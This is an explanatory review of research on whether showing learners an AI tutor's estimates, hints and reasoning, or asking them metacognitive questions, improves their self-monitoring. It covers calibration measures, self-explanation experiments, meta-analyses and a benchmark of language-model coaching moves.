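# Transparent AI tutors and learners' self-monitoring

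## Self-monitoring and what a tutor can show

An AI tutor is software that sets a learner problems, tracks her work and responds with hints, corrections and further problems. It can also show her its estimate of what she knows, its reason for a hint, or its reasoning about the problem. Designers who show these things hope that learners will judge their own understanding better and plan their study accordingly. The fear is that learners will rely on the software's judgment instead. Which happens depends on how people keep track of what they know, a question psychologists were studying long before today's chatbots.

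Suppose a 14-year-old has to solve 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5. She multiplies the x by 3 but forgets to multiply the 2, so she writes 3x − 2 = 2x + 5 and gets x = 7. She can discover the error without help by substituting x = 7 into the original equation, which gives 15 on the left and 19 on the right. The tutor then displays a hint that the 3 multiplies everything inside the brackets. She writes 3x − 6 = 2x + 5, gets x = 11, finds that both sides equal 27, and is rightly sure of her answer. However, substitution can't show whether she understands how to expand brackets. That depends on whether she would expand the next bracket correctly without a hint, and a right answer reached with a hint is weak evidence that she would.

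When people work without help from software, the quality of their work is a fair guide to their skill. But Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a synthesis of research on people working with language models, argues that once an AI system does part of the work, what someone produces, what they understand, how able they feel and how accurate that feeling is can all change independently.

### Monitoring, control and the cycle of study

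Self-monitoring is keeping track, while learning, of what one does and does not understand. A self-assessment is an explicit verdict, such as "I can do brackets". Both belong to metacognition, a term the psychologist John Flavell introduced in the 1970s for people's knowledge and regulation of their own thinking. In *The impact of artificial intelligence on students' metacognition*, a review of 22 studies, Ji and Tan (2026) quote his definition and, like most later frameworks, divide regulation into planning, monitoring and evaluation. Flavell's knowledge component covers persons, tasks and strategies. The algebra learner might know that she rushes brackets (person), that brackets on both sides of an equation mean more steps (task), and that substituting her answer back into the equation catches mistakes (strategy).

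The standard account of how learners regulate their thinking comes from Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*. They split thinking into an object-level, where the learner does the work, such as expanding a bracket, and a meta-level, which holds a model of how that work is going. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta-level, which updates the model, and control is the flow down, which starts, continues, changes or stops the work. They compare monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. Control alone gives the learner no information about how the work is going, just as speaking into the handset gives no information about the other end.

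A tutor can step in at any of these points. It can change the work itself by giving a hint about the 3. It can support the learner's monitoring by showing a chart of her progress. It can also take over part of her control by picking the next exercise, and she may never notice that there was a decision to make.

Nelson and Narens also classify the judgements as retrospective or prospective. "Is this answer right?" is a retrospective judgement of confidence in an answer already given. "Do I understand this?" is mostly a prediction about a later test, which they call a judgement of learning. They distinguish it from predictions of how hard something will be to learn and of whether an answer that cannot currently be recalled is still in memory. They report that these three kinds of prediction do not correlate highly with one another, so a tutor that improves one of these judgements may not improve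 the others.

Monitoring and control are part of a longer cycle called self-regulated learning. Zimmerman (2002), in *Becoming a Self-Regulated Learner*, divides it into forethought (analysing the task, setting goals, planning), performance (using the chosen strategy while observing oneself) and self-reflection (judging the result, explaining it, reacting to it). Self-reflection in one cycle shapes forethought in the next. For example, learners who attribute a bad score to their method, rather than to a fixed lack of ability, have a reason to try a different method next time.

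Philip Winne and Allyson Hadwin divide the cycle into four phases. The University of Victoria's *Self-Regulated Learning* (2017), a student handout, calls them task definition, goal-setting and planning, strategy enactment, and regulation and adaptation. Their model differs from Zimmerman's partly in its labels, but *A Theoretical Review of Winne and Hadwin's Model of Self-Regulated Learning* (2007) emphasizes that monitoring and control occur within every phase. This matters for tutors because a learner can misread the task, set a poor goal or misjudge her progress, and each is a separate failure of monitoring. In *Learning Analytics for Self-Regulated Learning*, Winne describes a single act of monitoring, in which the learner evaluates a product, such as a solved equation, by comparing it with her standards for it. If her only standard is "it looks like the example in the book", she can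 make the comparison perfectly and still reach a wrong evaluation.

### What a wrong judgement costs

In many models of study, the learner sets a target level of mastery and keeps studying until she estimates that she has reached it. If she overestimates her progress, she stops too early. Nelson and Narens report an experiment in which people could study each item for as long as they liked and were told to continue until they were sure they would recall them all. They recalled 49% on the test.

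One reason is that people judge too soon. Just after studying something, they still have it in short-term memory, and they take that as a sign that they will remember it later. Nelson and Narens mention early results in which a short delay before the judgement made it more accurate. The algebra learner is badly placed to judge whether she can expand brackets while she is looking at x = 11 with the hint still on the screen.

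Judging one's overall understanding to be poor is little help to a learner who cannot tell which parts are weak. Thiede, Anderson and Therriault (2003), in *Accuracy of Metacognitive Monitoring Affects Learning of Texts*, tested this with 66 university students. Everyone read six expository texts, rated their understanding of each, took a test, chose which texts to reread, and took a longer test. One group wrote five keywords for each text after reading all six, another wrote them straight after each text, and a control group wrote none. The keyword task was meant to vary how well students could monitor their understanding, since keywords written after a delay have to come from long-term memory.

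Ratings in the delayed group predicted test scores far better than ratings in the other two, although all three groups did about equally well on the first test. Students in the delayed group were also much more consistent in choosing to reread the texts they had rated lowest. The correlation between a text's rating and the choice to reread it was −0.79, compared with about −0.35 in the other groups. On the first test, the delayed group had averaged 27% on the texts they chose to reread, while the other groups had averaged 43% and 44% on theirs. All groups reread about the same number of texts. On the final test, the delayed group got 69% of the repeated questions and 66% of the new ones right, while the other groups scored between 51% and 56%.

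Scores picked for being low tend to rise on a second test anyway. This must explain some of the delayed group's climb from 27% to 71% on the texts it reread, but it cannot explain that group's lead across all six texts. The experiment is small and concerns prose, and algebra allows checks, such as substitution, that a text on Norse settlements does not. Even so, it is good evidence that better monitoring leads to better choices and, through them, to more learning, which the case for transparency depends on.

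Researchers disagree about how learners use judgements of their own knowledge to choose what to study. Metcalfe and Kornell (2005) argue that the gap-closing model does not fit more recent data, and propose instead that people work in a "region of proximal learning", on material just beyond what they already know. On that account, a learner who sees that she is very weak at quadratic equations may sensibly leave them for later. A wrong judgement misdirects her under either model, but the models predict different choices when her judgement is accurate. A designer who expects every low score on a display to send the learner straight to that topic is assuming the gap-closing model.

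### The parts of a tutor

The classic form of tutoring software is the intelligent tutoring system, which follows a learner's work step by step and adapts hints and exercises to it. Bull and Kay (2013), in *Open Learner Models as Drivers for Metacognitive Processes*, describe three main components. The domain model represents the subject. For algebra, it would include skills such as expanding brackets and collecting like terms, and how they depend on one another. The learner model is a running estimate of what the learner knows, which the software infers from her answers, attempts, hint requests and the time she takes. The pedagogical model contains the teaching rules for choosing what comes next, based on the other two models.

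Learner models differ widely in how easily a learner could read them. Tanimoto (2005), in *Dimensions of Transparency in Open Learner Models*, starts with the simplest, the overlay model, which keeps one score per skill. A designer can open it by printing the list. A model that spreads probability over correct ideas and known misconceptions is harder to make readable. For the learner above, it might assign a probability of 0.7 to "multiplies only the first term in a bracket". That is far more useful than a score, but the categories come from teachers' vocabulary, and anyone still learning to expand brackets may be unable to follow the inference behind the 0.7.

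A tutor built on a large language model need not have separate parts. The model, a network trained on text, generates each reply from the designers' instructions, the problem and the conversation so far. The same network holds both the knowledge of algebra and the ways of teaching it, and the only record of the learner may be the transcript. Developers can add an explicit learner model, and instructions can turn a general chatbot into something close to a purpose-built tutor. Ji and Tan therefore treat "learning-oriented" and "general-purpose" AI as two ends of a continuum. In their studies, learning-oriented systems more often guided learners without giving answers, while general-purpose systems more often answered or corrected directly.

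Without written teaching rules, it is also hard to know when a tutor will hold back. Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar (2026), in *MetaCLASS*, tested this with 1,015 mathematics coaching conversations generated by a language model following a teaching plan. At each turn, a model had to choose among eleven moves, such as asking about the goal, probing an uncertainty or staying silent. The best result among nine openly available models was 43.2% agreement with the planned move, on the easiest problem set. The plan called for silence in 41.7% of turns, but the models chose it in 6.6%. These figures measure agreement with a plan written by another language model, and no students took part, so they give no direct estimate of harm. They do suggest that the models tend to speak when the plan calls for silence, and a tutor that speaks at every turn leaves the learner little chance to notice an error herself.

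### What a tutor can show

Tanimoto calls a system transparent if it makes some of its inner workings visible to the user. For a tutor there are four candidates:

- its estimate of the learner, for instance a bar that stands at 55% for expanding brackets (a learner model that the learner can see is an open learner model);
- its reason for a hint or an exercise, such as "you left a term unmultiplied in three of your last four brackets";
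- its reasoning about the problem, either worked steps or, with a language model, the reasoning trace, the intermediate text that the model writes before its answer;
- a record of how the learner has used help: how many hints, how soon after starting, how often she went straight to the full solution.

The items on this list inform different judgements. A reasoning trace is about the equation and contains no information about the learner. It helps her judge whether her answer is right, but helps her judge whether she understands only if she compares it with her own attempt. The estimate and the help record are about her. A hint explanation usually covers both the equation and the learner, and its value depends on how it was produced. A rule-based tutor can display the actual rule that selected the hint. When a language model has to explain its hint, it generates more text, which can be plausible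 without describing what led to the hint.

Tanimoto distinguishes how much of the model learners can see from the help they get in interpreting it and the means of confirming that its contents are genuine. He warns that details learners cannot follow may confuse or upset them, and that learners who know how the software scores them may produce whatever it rewards. In his example, a student could satisfy an essay grader that ignores word order by using the right vocabulary in any sequence. Designers of open models may also keep only what is easy to explain and leave out the diagnosis of misconceptions that made the model worth having.

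### How showing it could help, and how it could harm

The most direct benefit would be a standard for learners to judge themselves against. Zimmerman lists three: one's own earlier performance, someone else's performance, or an absolute criterion. A learner on her own may have none of these. A bar at 55% gives her a criterion, and knowing that it stood at 30% last week lets her compare herself with her earlier performance. The choice of standard matters. Zimmerman observes that novices tend to compare themselves with other learners, who are improving too, and that this leads them to blame their ability. Bull and Kay discuss Simprac, a tutor for medical students that lists the learner's actions in a simulated consultation, prompts her for her view of them, and compares her with the course author's expectations and with a matched group. They suggest that comparing a student with an expert could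 discourage her, and could also mislead her, since experts may use strategies that do not suit a beginner.

A tutor can also show how a competent person checks work. If the tutor's displayed reasoning includes trying x = 7, finding 15 on one side and 19 on the other, and going back to the bracket, the learner sees a check catch an error, which the bare answer x = 11 would not have shown her. Liu and colleagues map the phases of one model's reasoning traces onto planning, monitoring and evaluation, which suggests that the traces contain something a learner could copy. But she has to read the trace as a method. If she reads it as a route to the answer, she may gain nothing but a sense of ease, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition* notes that such ease can create an illusion of being correct.

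The learner may also disagree with the tutor's estimate. If the bar stands at 55% and she believes she has brackets under control, one of the two estimates is wrong, and she has to look at evidence to find out which. Tanimoto describes a "negotiated" learner model for such cases, in which the learner can contest the estimate with new evidence and record her objection if the system does not change it. Koch reaches a similar conclusion from research on explanations outside education, which is that explanations that mainly read well tend to raise confidence, while those that expose a difference between the user's reasoning and the system's can improve self-monitoring. All of this assumes that the learner has already formed her own judgement.

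A learner may not have her own estimate of what she understands, and showing her the tutor's workings could then do harm. She sees the tutor's estimate before she has asked herself whether she understands, and if she simply accepts it, she defers to the tutor instead of using her own judgement. Zimmerman, writing about human teachers, warned that even if a teacher could accommodate every student's limitation at every moment, the help could undermine the student's developing ability to self-regulate. Thiede and colleagues had the same concern about their keyword experiment. They told students their total score but withheld the scores for individual texts, because that feedback might have reduced the need to monitor. An open learner model gives learners roughly the information that the experiment withheld.

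During practice, it can be hard to tell whether a tutor is helping or harming a learner's self-monitoring. A learner who copies the tutor's accurate estimate of her ability will choose good exercises, and so will one who has learned to make the estimate herself. To tell them apart, someone has to take the tutor away and ask each learner how well she thinks she can do.

### Measuring the judgement

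Calibration is how closely a learner's confidence matches her actual performance. Researchers usually ask learners to rate their confidence on each problem from 0 to 1, then score the answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong. *Accuracy of confidence judgments* (2010) defines bias as the mean confidence minus the mean score, so a positive figure means overconfidence. Absolute accuracy is the average of the squared differences between confidence and score on each problem. It ignores the direction of the error, and lower figures mean greater accuracy.

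Suppose the learner does four problems.

| Problem | Confidence | Score | Gap | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 (right) | −0.1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 (wrong) | +0.8 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1 (right) | −0.4 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0 (wrong) | +0.7 | 0.49 |
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.5 | +0.25 | 0.325 |

Her bias is +0.25 and her absolute accuracy is 0.325. A learner with the same results who put 0.5 on everything would do better on both measures, with a bias of zero and an absolute accuracy of 0.25.

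To decide what to practise, the learner most needs to know whether her confidence is higher on the problems she got right than on those she got wrong, and neither figure isolates this. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, call this sensitivity and recommend measuring it with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Each point on the curve uses a cutoff, and any confidence at or above it counts as high. The point plots the share of right answers with high confidence against the share of wrong answers with high confidence, and lowering the cutoff gives the next point. At a cutoff of 0.9, half of the learner's right answers and none of her wrong ones have high confidence. At 0.8, half of each do. At 0.7, half of the right answers and all of the wrong ones do, and at 0.6, all of her answers do. The area under the curve (AUC) is 0.5, which is chance level.

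A simpler way to get the same number is to pair each right answer with each wrong one and find how often the right one had the higher confidence. Problem 1 (0.9) was rated above both wrong answers and problem 3 (0.6) below both, so the right answer had the higher confidence in two of the four pairs. This is no better than chance, so her ratings contain no information about which problems to go back to.

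The measures can move independently, as two small changes to her ratings show.

| Confidence on problems 1 to 4 (right, wrong, right, wrong) | Bias | Absolute accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.7 (as above) | +0.25 | 0.325 | 0.5 |
| 0.65, 0.55, 0.35, 0.45 (everything lowered by 0.25) | 0 | 0.2625 | 0.5 |
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 (same ratings, better placed) | +0.25 | 0.225 | 1.0 |

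A learner who reads on the screen that she is overconfident might lower all her confidence ratings. Her bias disappears and her absolute accuracy improves, but she is no better at telling her good answers from her bad ones. In the bottom row, she is as overconfident as before but knows exactly which two problems she got wrong. Bias can be zero because overconfidence on some answers cancels underconfidence on others. Absolute accuracy depends on both how confident she is overall and which answers she is confident about, so it doesn't show which of the two is at fault. AUC ignores the overall level, so a learner who gives 0.99 to every right answer and 0.98 to every wrong one scores a perfect 1.0, even though she is almost certain of her wrong answers and may well stop studying.

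AUC also has limitations. It is undefined for a learner who gets everything right or everything wrong. With only four problems it is very coarse, and swapping the ratings 0.6 and 0.7 in the original example would raise it from 0.5 to 0.75. It also depends on how well people do the task. Fleming and Lau point out that the same person appears more sensitive on an easy task than on a hard one. This is a serious problem for research on tutors, which are meant to change performance, because a higher AUC after hints need not mean better self-knowledge. Fleming and Lau suggest either equalising performance before comparing AUCs, for instance by adjusting the task's difficulty for each person, or estimating the sensitivity of an ideal judge with the same performance and expressing the learner's sensitivity as a fraction of it.

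Older studies mostly used correlations between confidence and score. Fleming and Lau object that these correlations shift with a person's general tendency to give high or low ratings. Their objection applies to both correlations that Thiede and colleagues computed, which showed the same pattern. But the students' choices and test scores also changed along with their ratings, which supports Thiede and colleagues' conclusion despite this objection.

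A learner's measured bias also depends on which score her confidence is compared with. Suppose she rates her confidence at 0.9 on each of four problems and, with hints, gets all four right. Her bias is −0.1, close to perfect. After practice, she takes a test without the tutor and gets one of four similar problems right. If her earlier ratings are treated as predictions of that test, her bias is +0.65. She overestimated her understanding, even though she judged her hinted answers accurately.

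Many studies of metacognition collect no confidence ratings and rely on questionnaires or logs of behaviour, which may not agree with the ratings or with each other. Winne explains why. Questionnaire items ask about studying in general ("When you study…"), and learners answer from memory, which is incomplete and distorted. Their answers may correspond only weakly to what they did in a particular session, though they are a reasonable guide to what learners believe about their studying, and those beliefs shape what they attend to. Logs record what learners did but not why. A highlighted sentence shows that the reader judged it against some standard, but not which standard, and the record of a downloaded file does not show that anyone read it. In a tutor, a learner might request a hint because she has correctly noticed that she is stuck, because she wants to confirm a step she is fairly sure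 of, or because she would like the answer. A student can therefore report that she always checks her work, leave a log with no sign of checking, and give confidence ratings with an AUC of 0.8, without any contradiction among the three measures.

This limits what the existing research on AI can establish. The 22 studies that Ji and Tan reviewed had different main outcomes, including awareness, strategy use, regulation, engagement and reflection, and they warn against treating these as equivalent. Only two studies mainly measured how well learners' judgements matched their performance. In one, a chatbot that gave metacognitive feedback (feedback on how the student was learning) raised sensitivity above that of a control group. In the other, the self-evaluations of students who used ChatGPT no longer matched their results.

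## Prompts that ask learners to check their own understanding

A tutor can encourage self-monitoring without showing the learner anything about how it works, by asking a question such as "Which step are you least sure of?" Researchers call a question or instruction a metacognitive prompt if it gets learners to plan, check or explain their own thinking. Psychologists have tested such prompts for over thirty years, and the results provide a baseline for judging transparency features. A chart of the learner's skills, for example, takes work to build, and she may defer to it, so it is worth adding only if it helps her more than a simple question would.

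"Prompt" here means something the software puts to the learner, not an instruction typed into a language model. The newer sense is spreading. Breitwieser, Bittermann and colleagues found that 19% of the publications using the word in 2025 referred to AI.

### Four kinds of question

Suppose the algebra learner has just corrected 3x − 2 to 3x − 6. A self-explanation prompt would be "Why is it 6 and not 2?" Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), a research summary for teachers, stresses that such prompts contain no additional facts or explanations. She has to supply the rule herself, and linking the step to a rule should help her with the next bracket, which will have different numbers. The question also tests her understanding. If she can only answer "because the hint said so", she has found a gap that getting the right answer, x = 11, had hidden.

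A planning prompt, such as "What will you do first?", comes before the work. Once a learner has decided to expand the bracket and then collect the x terms, she can compare her progress with that plan.

Monitoring prompts appear while the learner is working. Russ, Karl and colleagues (2025), in *Metakognitive Leitfragen in Digitalen Lernumgebungen*, give the example "Which main points have I not yet understood?" The theory is that many learners can check their understanding but do not think to do so. Thomann and Deutscher (2025), in *Scaffolding through prompts in digital learning*, accordingly describe prompts as a way to activate strategies that learners already have. This implies that prompts are less useful to learners who lack those strategies. For example, a learner who does not know how to substitute 7 into the equation can only guess when asked "Is x = 7 right?" Because learners' judgements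 tend to be more accurate after a delay, it may be better to ask ten minutes after a hint than straight away.

Reflection prompts come after the task. An example from Russ and colleagues is "Did I go about it the way I had planned?" This question steers the learner towards blaming her method, which she can change, rather than her ability.

### What the experiments found

Research on self-explanation began with students who had not been prompted to explain. In *Self-explanations*, Chi, Bassok and colleagues (1989) had college students think aloud while studying worked examples in mechanics, then gave them problems to solve. The better solvers had explained many more of the steps to themselves and had judged more accurately what they did and did not understand. The weaker solvers had monitored their understanding inaccurately and went back to the examples for help. Explaining the steps may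 not have caused the better performance, since strong students might do all these things anyway.

In *Eliciting self-explanations improves understanding* (1994), Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues asked 14 eighth-graders to explain each line of a passage on the human circulatory system, while 10 others read the passage twice. From pretest to posttest, the prompted students' scores rose 32 percentage points and the others' rose 22. All the students who explained the most ended with a correct picture of how blood circulates. The groups were small, and explaining every line takes longer than rereading it, so extra study time may account for part of the difference.

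Neither of these experiments tested whether prompting improves self-assessment. Fukaya (2013) tested this with texts and reported that readers judged their comprehension more accurately when they generated explanations, but not when they only expected to explain. That fits the idea that learners notice gaps in their understanding when they try to explain something and fail.

Comparing the effects of asking learners for an explanation and giving them one is more relevant to transparency. Clearing House Unterricht describes an experiment by Eckhardt and colleagues (2013) in which 124 eighth-graders used a computer simulation of predator and prey populations in two 90-minute sessions. Some had to describe and interpret their results themselves, some received a complete interpretation from the program, and some got no support. Students who interpreted the results themselves did best on the knowledge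 tests, followed by those who received the interpretation. The researchers assigned whole classes to the conditions, so differences between classes may have affected the results, and the program explained the biology, not its own decisions. Still, designers who compare an explanation only with no explanation may miss that asking learners to explain works better, as it did in this experiment.

Aleven and Koedinger (2002), in *An effective metacognitive strategy*, added self-explanation to an intelligent tutoring system for school geometry. All students calculated angles step by step. One group also had to name the geometric rule that justified each step, and the tutor checked both the angle and the rule. In two classroom experiments, the students who explained their steps became better at justifying them and did better on transfer problems, which differed from those they had practised. Lyu,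 Li and Yang (2026), in *Study-Strategy Clusters from EdNet Logs Track Engagement, Not Mastery*, cite this as evidence that prompted self-explanation improves on procedural practice alone. However, the students also got feedback on their explanations, so the experiments do not show what effect the prompts would have had without feedback.

Maria Bannert's experiments use hypermedia, linked pages that learners can read in any order. Planning and monitoring matter more here than with a tutor that picks the next exercise, because nothing stops a student from spending half an hour on irrelevant pages. In a 2015 experiment, Bannert and colleagues let university students configure their own metacognitive prompts before they began. These students spent more time on relevant pages than students without prompts, and did better on questions that required them to apply the material. They still had an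 advantage three weeks later, when they studied something new without prompts.

A later experiment from the same line of research was less encouraging. *Do self-created metacognitive prompts promote short- and long-term effects* (Engelmann, Bannert and Melzner, 2021) compared 28 learners who wrote their own prompts with 29 who had none. Everyone studied for 40 minutes while thinking aloud. The prompts had no clear effect on how the learners studied or how much they learned.

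Roger Azevedo's MetaTutor combines hypermedia with on-screen characters that prompt the learner to set subgoals, judge her understanding of a page or write a summary. In 2012, Azevedo and colleagues reported an experiment in which 69 undergraduates used it for two hours to study the circulatory system. One group received prompts and feedback on how they carried out each activity, another received the same prompts without feedback, and a third received neither. The students who got both learned more for the time they spent. Prompts without feedback did not produce this advantage. The result makes sense if learners are poor judges of their own understanding. Someone who answers "Yes, I understand this page" when she doesn't will carry on as before unless a quiz or other feedback shows her that she is wrong.

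### How large the effects are

Meta-analyses combine experiments by converting each result to an effect size (d or g), which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. With an effect size of 0.4, the average learner with prompts scores higher than about two-thirds of learners without them.

The newest meta-analysis of prompts, by Thomann and Deutscher, covers 68 experiments in digital learning published between 1999 and 2022. Prompts raised learning by 0.39 on average, but the results were skewed in a way that suggests studies with disappointing results went unpublished. A standard correction filled in 21 studies that appeared to be missing and lowered the estimate to 0.22. The meta-analysis also counted suggestions, feedback and statements about the subject as prompts, so even the lower figure doesn't measure only the effect of asking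 learners to think about their thinking.

Lin Guo's meta-analysis is more relevant because it covers only metacognitive prompts in computer-based learning and separates learning from self-regulation. *Using Metacognitive Prompts to Promote Self-Regulated Learning and Academic Performance*, which Guo (2021) presented at a conference, reported effects of 0.45 on performance and 0.38 on self-regulation. According to Russ and colleagues, the journal article that followed in 2022 included 45 studies with 2,783 participants and found that the average prompted learner did better than 66% of those without prompts. This corresponds to an effect of about 0.4. Guo considered publication bias unlikely. Only 21% of the participants were school pupils, so the average mostly describes adults.

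Bisra and colleagues (2018) combined 64 studies of self-explanation, with 5,917 learners, and found an effect size of 0.55 on learning. Over 90% of the studies were experiments, according to Clearing House Unterricht. Self-explanation prompts had a smaller advantage over instructional explanations and other kinds of prompt than over no prompt. In *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning*, Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr (2017) found small to moderate gains in procedures, concepts and transfer on immediate tests. They called for more research on self-explanation in classrooms.

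| Meta-analysis | What it covers | Effect on learning | Effect on self-regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomann and Deutscher | Digital prompts of all kinds | 0.39 (0.22 after correction) | not covered |
| Guo, 2021 figures | Metacognitive prompts on computers | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Bisra and colleagues | Self-explanation prompts | 0.55 | not covered |

Broader programmes to improve self-regulation have effects of similar size. *Does Technology-Based Learning Environment Promote Students' Self-Regulated Learning* (2026) combines 51 studies of learning technology in general and finds an effect of 0.41 on self-regulation. *The effectiveness of self-regulated learning (SRL) interventions on L2 learning achievement* reports that Jansen and colleagues (2019) found effects of 0.50 on self-regulation and 0.49 on achievement for interventions at universities. In Jansen and colleagues' analysis, better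 self-regulation explained only part of the gain in achievement.

Measuring self-regulation while prompts are on the screen is also somewhat circular. If the software asks learners to set goals, they will set more goals, and a study that counts goals will record an improvement. More self-regulation doesn't mean better calibration either, because a student may assess her understanding twice as often and be just as wrong each time. The averages for self-regulation therefore don't show whether prompts make self-assessment more accurate. The evidence on that question comes from a handful of experiments, such as Fukaya's and the keyword experiment by Thiede and colleagues.

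### What makes a prompt work

Specific prompts tend to do better than general ones. In Thomann and Deutscher's analysis, prompts that referred to the task at hand had an average effect of 0.47, compared with 0.29 for prompts that would fit any task, and studies that used both had an average of 0.57. These differences were no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for whether the prompts were tailored to different groups of learners. Guo found that prompts worked better when they were specific and when they were adapted to the individual. The best wording may also depend on what the learner already knows. Thomann and Deutscher cite a study by Dirk Ifenthaler in which specific prompts suited people with little prior knowledge and general prompts suited those who knew enough to use the extra freedom.

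Timing appears to matter too. Prompts that responded to something the learner did had an effect of 0.45, compared with 0.24 for those that appeared at set times. This difference favors adaptive tutors, but some of it may come from feedback, because many of the responsive prompts followed a right or wrong answer. If a question appears only after mistakes, the learner can tell that she has made one. Guo's meta-analysis also found that metacognitive prompts worked better when combined with feedback, for instance on how effective the learner's strategies were.

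The content of the question may matter even more. In Bisra and colleagues' data, as tabulated by Clearing House Unterricht, prompts to explain a concept had an effect of 0.87, prompts to justify a decision had an effect of 0.42, and prompts to explain one's planning or performance had an effect of 0.19, though the last figure comes from just three studies. Thomann and Deutscher's average for metacognitive prompts is higher, at 0.37, but they counted self-explanation as metacognitive. Asking "Why does the 3 multiply the 2?" probably teaches more algebra than asking "How is your plan going?" because the learner has to think about algebra to answer it.

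The studies in all these comparisons also differ in other ways. Thomann and Deutscher found an average effect of 0.86 in East Asia, from five studies, and 0.28 in Europe. School students gained more than university students, and the effect was almost zero (0.07) in four studies of working adults. Geography itself seems unlikely to change how a question works, so differences in teaching, tests or publication habits are probably mixed up with the effects of design.

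### Why prompts fail

Answering a prompt properly takes effort now, and any benefit comes later, so a student with homework to finish has good reason to skip it or type "yes". Thomann addressed this problem while developing prompts for an office simulation used in vocational training. The simulation's logs triggered the prompts. After a trial, the designers merged some prompts that students had paid little attention to or that tended to appear together. In the next trial, with 222 vocational students, those who received the revised prompts solved problems significantly better than those who received none. Student feedback suggested that the design could still be improved.

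Engelmann and colleagues found something similar when they looked beyond the averages. Results in the later session were related to how much students had used their prompts. This doesn't show that prompts work for anyone who takes them seriously, because nobody assigned students to do so, and the ones who did may have been more diligent to begin with.

Even prompts that adapt to the learner can change what she reports about her studying without changing what she learns. In *Supporting Young Learners' Self-Regulated Learning in Computer-Based Learning Environments*, Pape (2024) compared 38 sixth-graders who received adaptive prompts for three weeks with 34 who received none. The prompted pupils reported more self-regulation but did not learn significantly more, and the effect on transfer depended on their earlier performance. In *Exploring the effects of metacognitive prompts on learning outcomes*,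 a laboratory experiment with 110 Czech undergraduates, Juhaňák, Juříková and colleagues (2025) found that prompting did not predict how much students learned. They recommend extra support for low achievers. This is consistent with the idea that prompts activate existing skills, since a student who has never learned to check her work needs someone to teach her how.

It is still unclear whether the benefits of prompts last after the prompts stop. *The Impact of Prompts and Feedback on the Performance* (2023) notes that in earlier hypermedia research, the benefits seemed to appear only within a single phase of learning. Bannert's 2015 experiment is a counterexample, but Engelmann and colleagues could not clearly reproduce its benefits. One possible remedy is to prompt often at first and then less and less, so that learners begin to question themselves. According to Clearing House Unterricht,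 Bisra and colleagues' meta-analysis leaves open whether this works.

A learner who checks her work only when the tutor prompts her still judges it herself, but she relies on the tutor's prompts to know when to check. In Nelson and Narens's terms, she has kept the monitoring and given up some of the control. This reliance weakens the claim that prompts are a risk-free alternative to transparency.

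### Can language models time the questions?

Traditional software needs a designer to write each prompt and the rule that triggers it. A language model can fit a question to what the learner has just written, which should make the question more specific. It is less clear whether the model can pick the right moment to ask. In the MetaCLASS test described earlier, models usually sent a message when the plan called for silence. Liu and colleagues based the test's eleven coaching moves on a standard questionnaire about metacognition that covers planning, monitoring, debugging (repairing a problem one has noticed) and evaluation.

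GPT-5.1, a language model, wrote both the student's and the coach's parts in the test conversations. Each simulated student was overconfident, underconfident or accurately calibrated, and sought help too little, too much or sensibly. An overconfident student, for example, says "obviously" and dismisses doubts. The plan for each conversation specified what would go wrong, how the student would show it, which move the coach should make and what that move should achieve. The table gives the share of turns in which the plan called for each move, and the share in which the four larger models chose it when given full instructions.

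| Coaching move | Sample wording | Planned | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about the goal | "What are you trying to find?" | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| Ask about the strategy | "What's your approach?" | 8.5% | 15.2% |
| Check progress | "How's it going?" | 5.5% | 6.4% |
| Point to a possible contradiction | "Does that fit with what you said?" | 10.3% | 10.9% |
| Locate a doubt | "What's making you hesitate?" | 6.9% | 16.0% |
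| Invite another strategy | "What else could you try?" | 4.4% | 2.9% |
| Suggest another representation | "Would a diagram help?" | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| Ask what help is needed | "What would help you move forward?" | 3.7% | 2.5% |
| Prompt reflection | "What worked here?" | 13.2% | 31.5% |
| Encourage | "Keep going." | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| Stay silent | | 41.7% | 6.6% |

The models asked for reflection more than twice as often as planned, mostly in place of silence, even though they were instructed to stay silent in roughly 35–50% of the coach's turns. They intervened in 93.4% of turns, 1.6 times the planned 58.3%. These figures come from Liu and colleagues, but they do not support the paper's claim that current models intervene 6 to 10 times more than is appropriate. The models still asked many unnecessary questions, and research on older software suggests that students start to ignore questions that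 come too often.

Removing the definitions and examples of the moves from the instructions reduced one small model's accuracy on the easiest problems from 34.4% to 5.1%. A version of a larger model that reasons before answering recognised 29% of the moments when a tutor should stay silent, compared with 5.7% for the version that does not. All nine models are well behind the strongest ones of late 2026, so today's tutors may time their questions better.

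A more basic limitation is that the planned move may not be the best one. Two experts read 30 of the conversations and agreed that the conversations followed their plans, but this does not show whether the plans would help a student. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that several moves may be reasonable at the same moment.

Research with real learners suggests that good questions are not enough. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that students in three educational settings hardly engaged with a chatbot that had carefully written metacognitive instructions, and that those who engaged more did not learn more. The survey also cites a study by Boettcher in which only 23% of students in engineering labs used language models for metacognitive tasks, and one by Contel and Cusi in which many students let ChatGPT do their reasoning. Students in Contel and Cusi's study who used ChatGPT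 to diagnose their own difficulties benefited more, but they may already have been better at monitoring, as may the diligent users of Engelmann's prompts.

Ji and Tan's review also reports that students in one study found an AI system's unrequested interventions repetitive. In another, students who used ChatGPT engaged in metacognitive activity less often than those who worked with a task list, which can't adapt to them or do the work for them. Telling learners how they are studying has had more promising results. The chatbot study that did this improved students' sensitivity, and an experiment in *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) found that feedback on learners' use of an AI assistant improved their scores on an unaided test.

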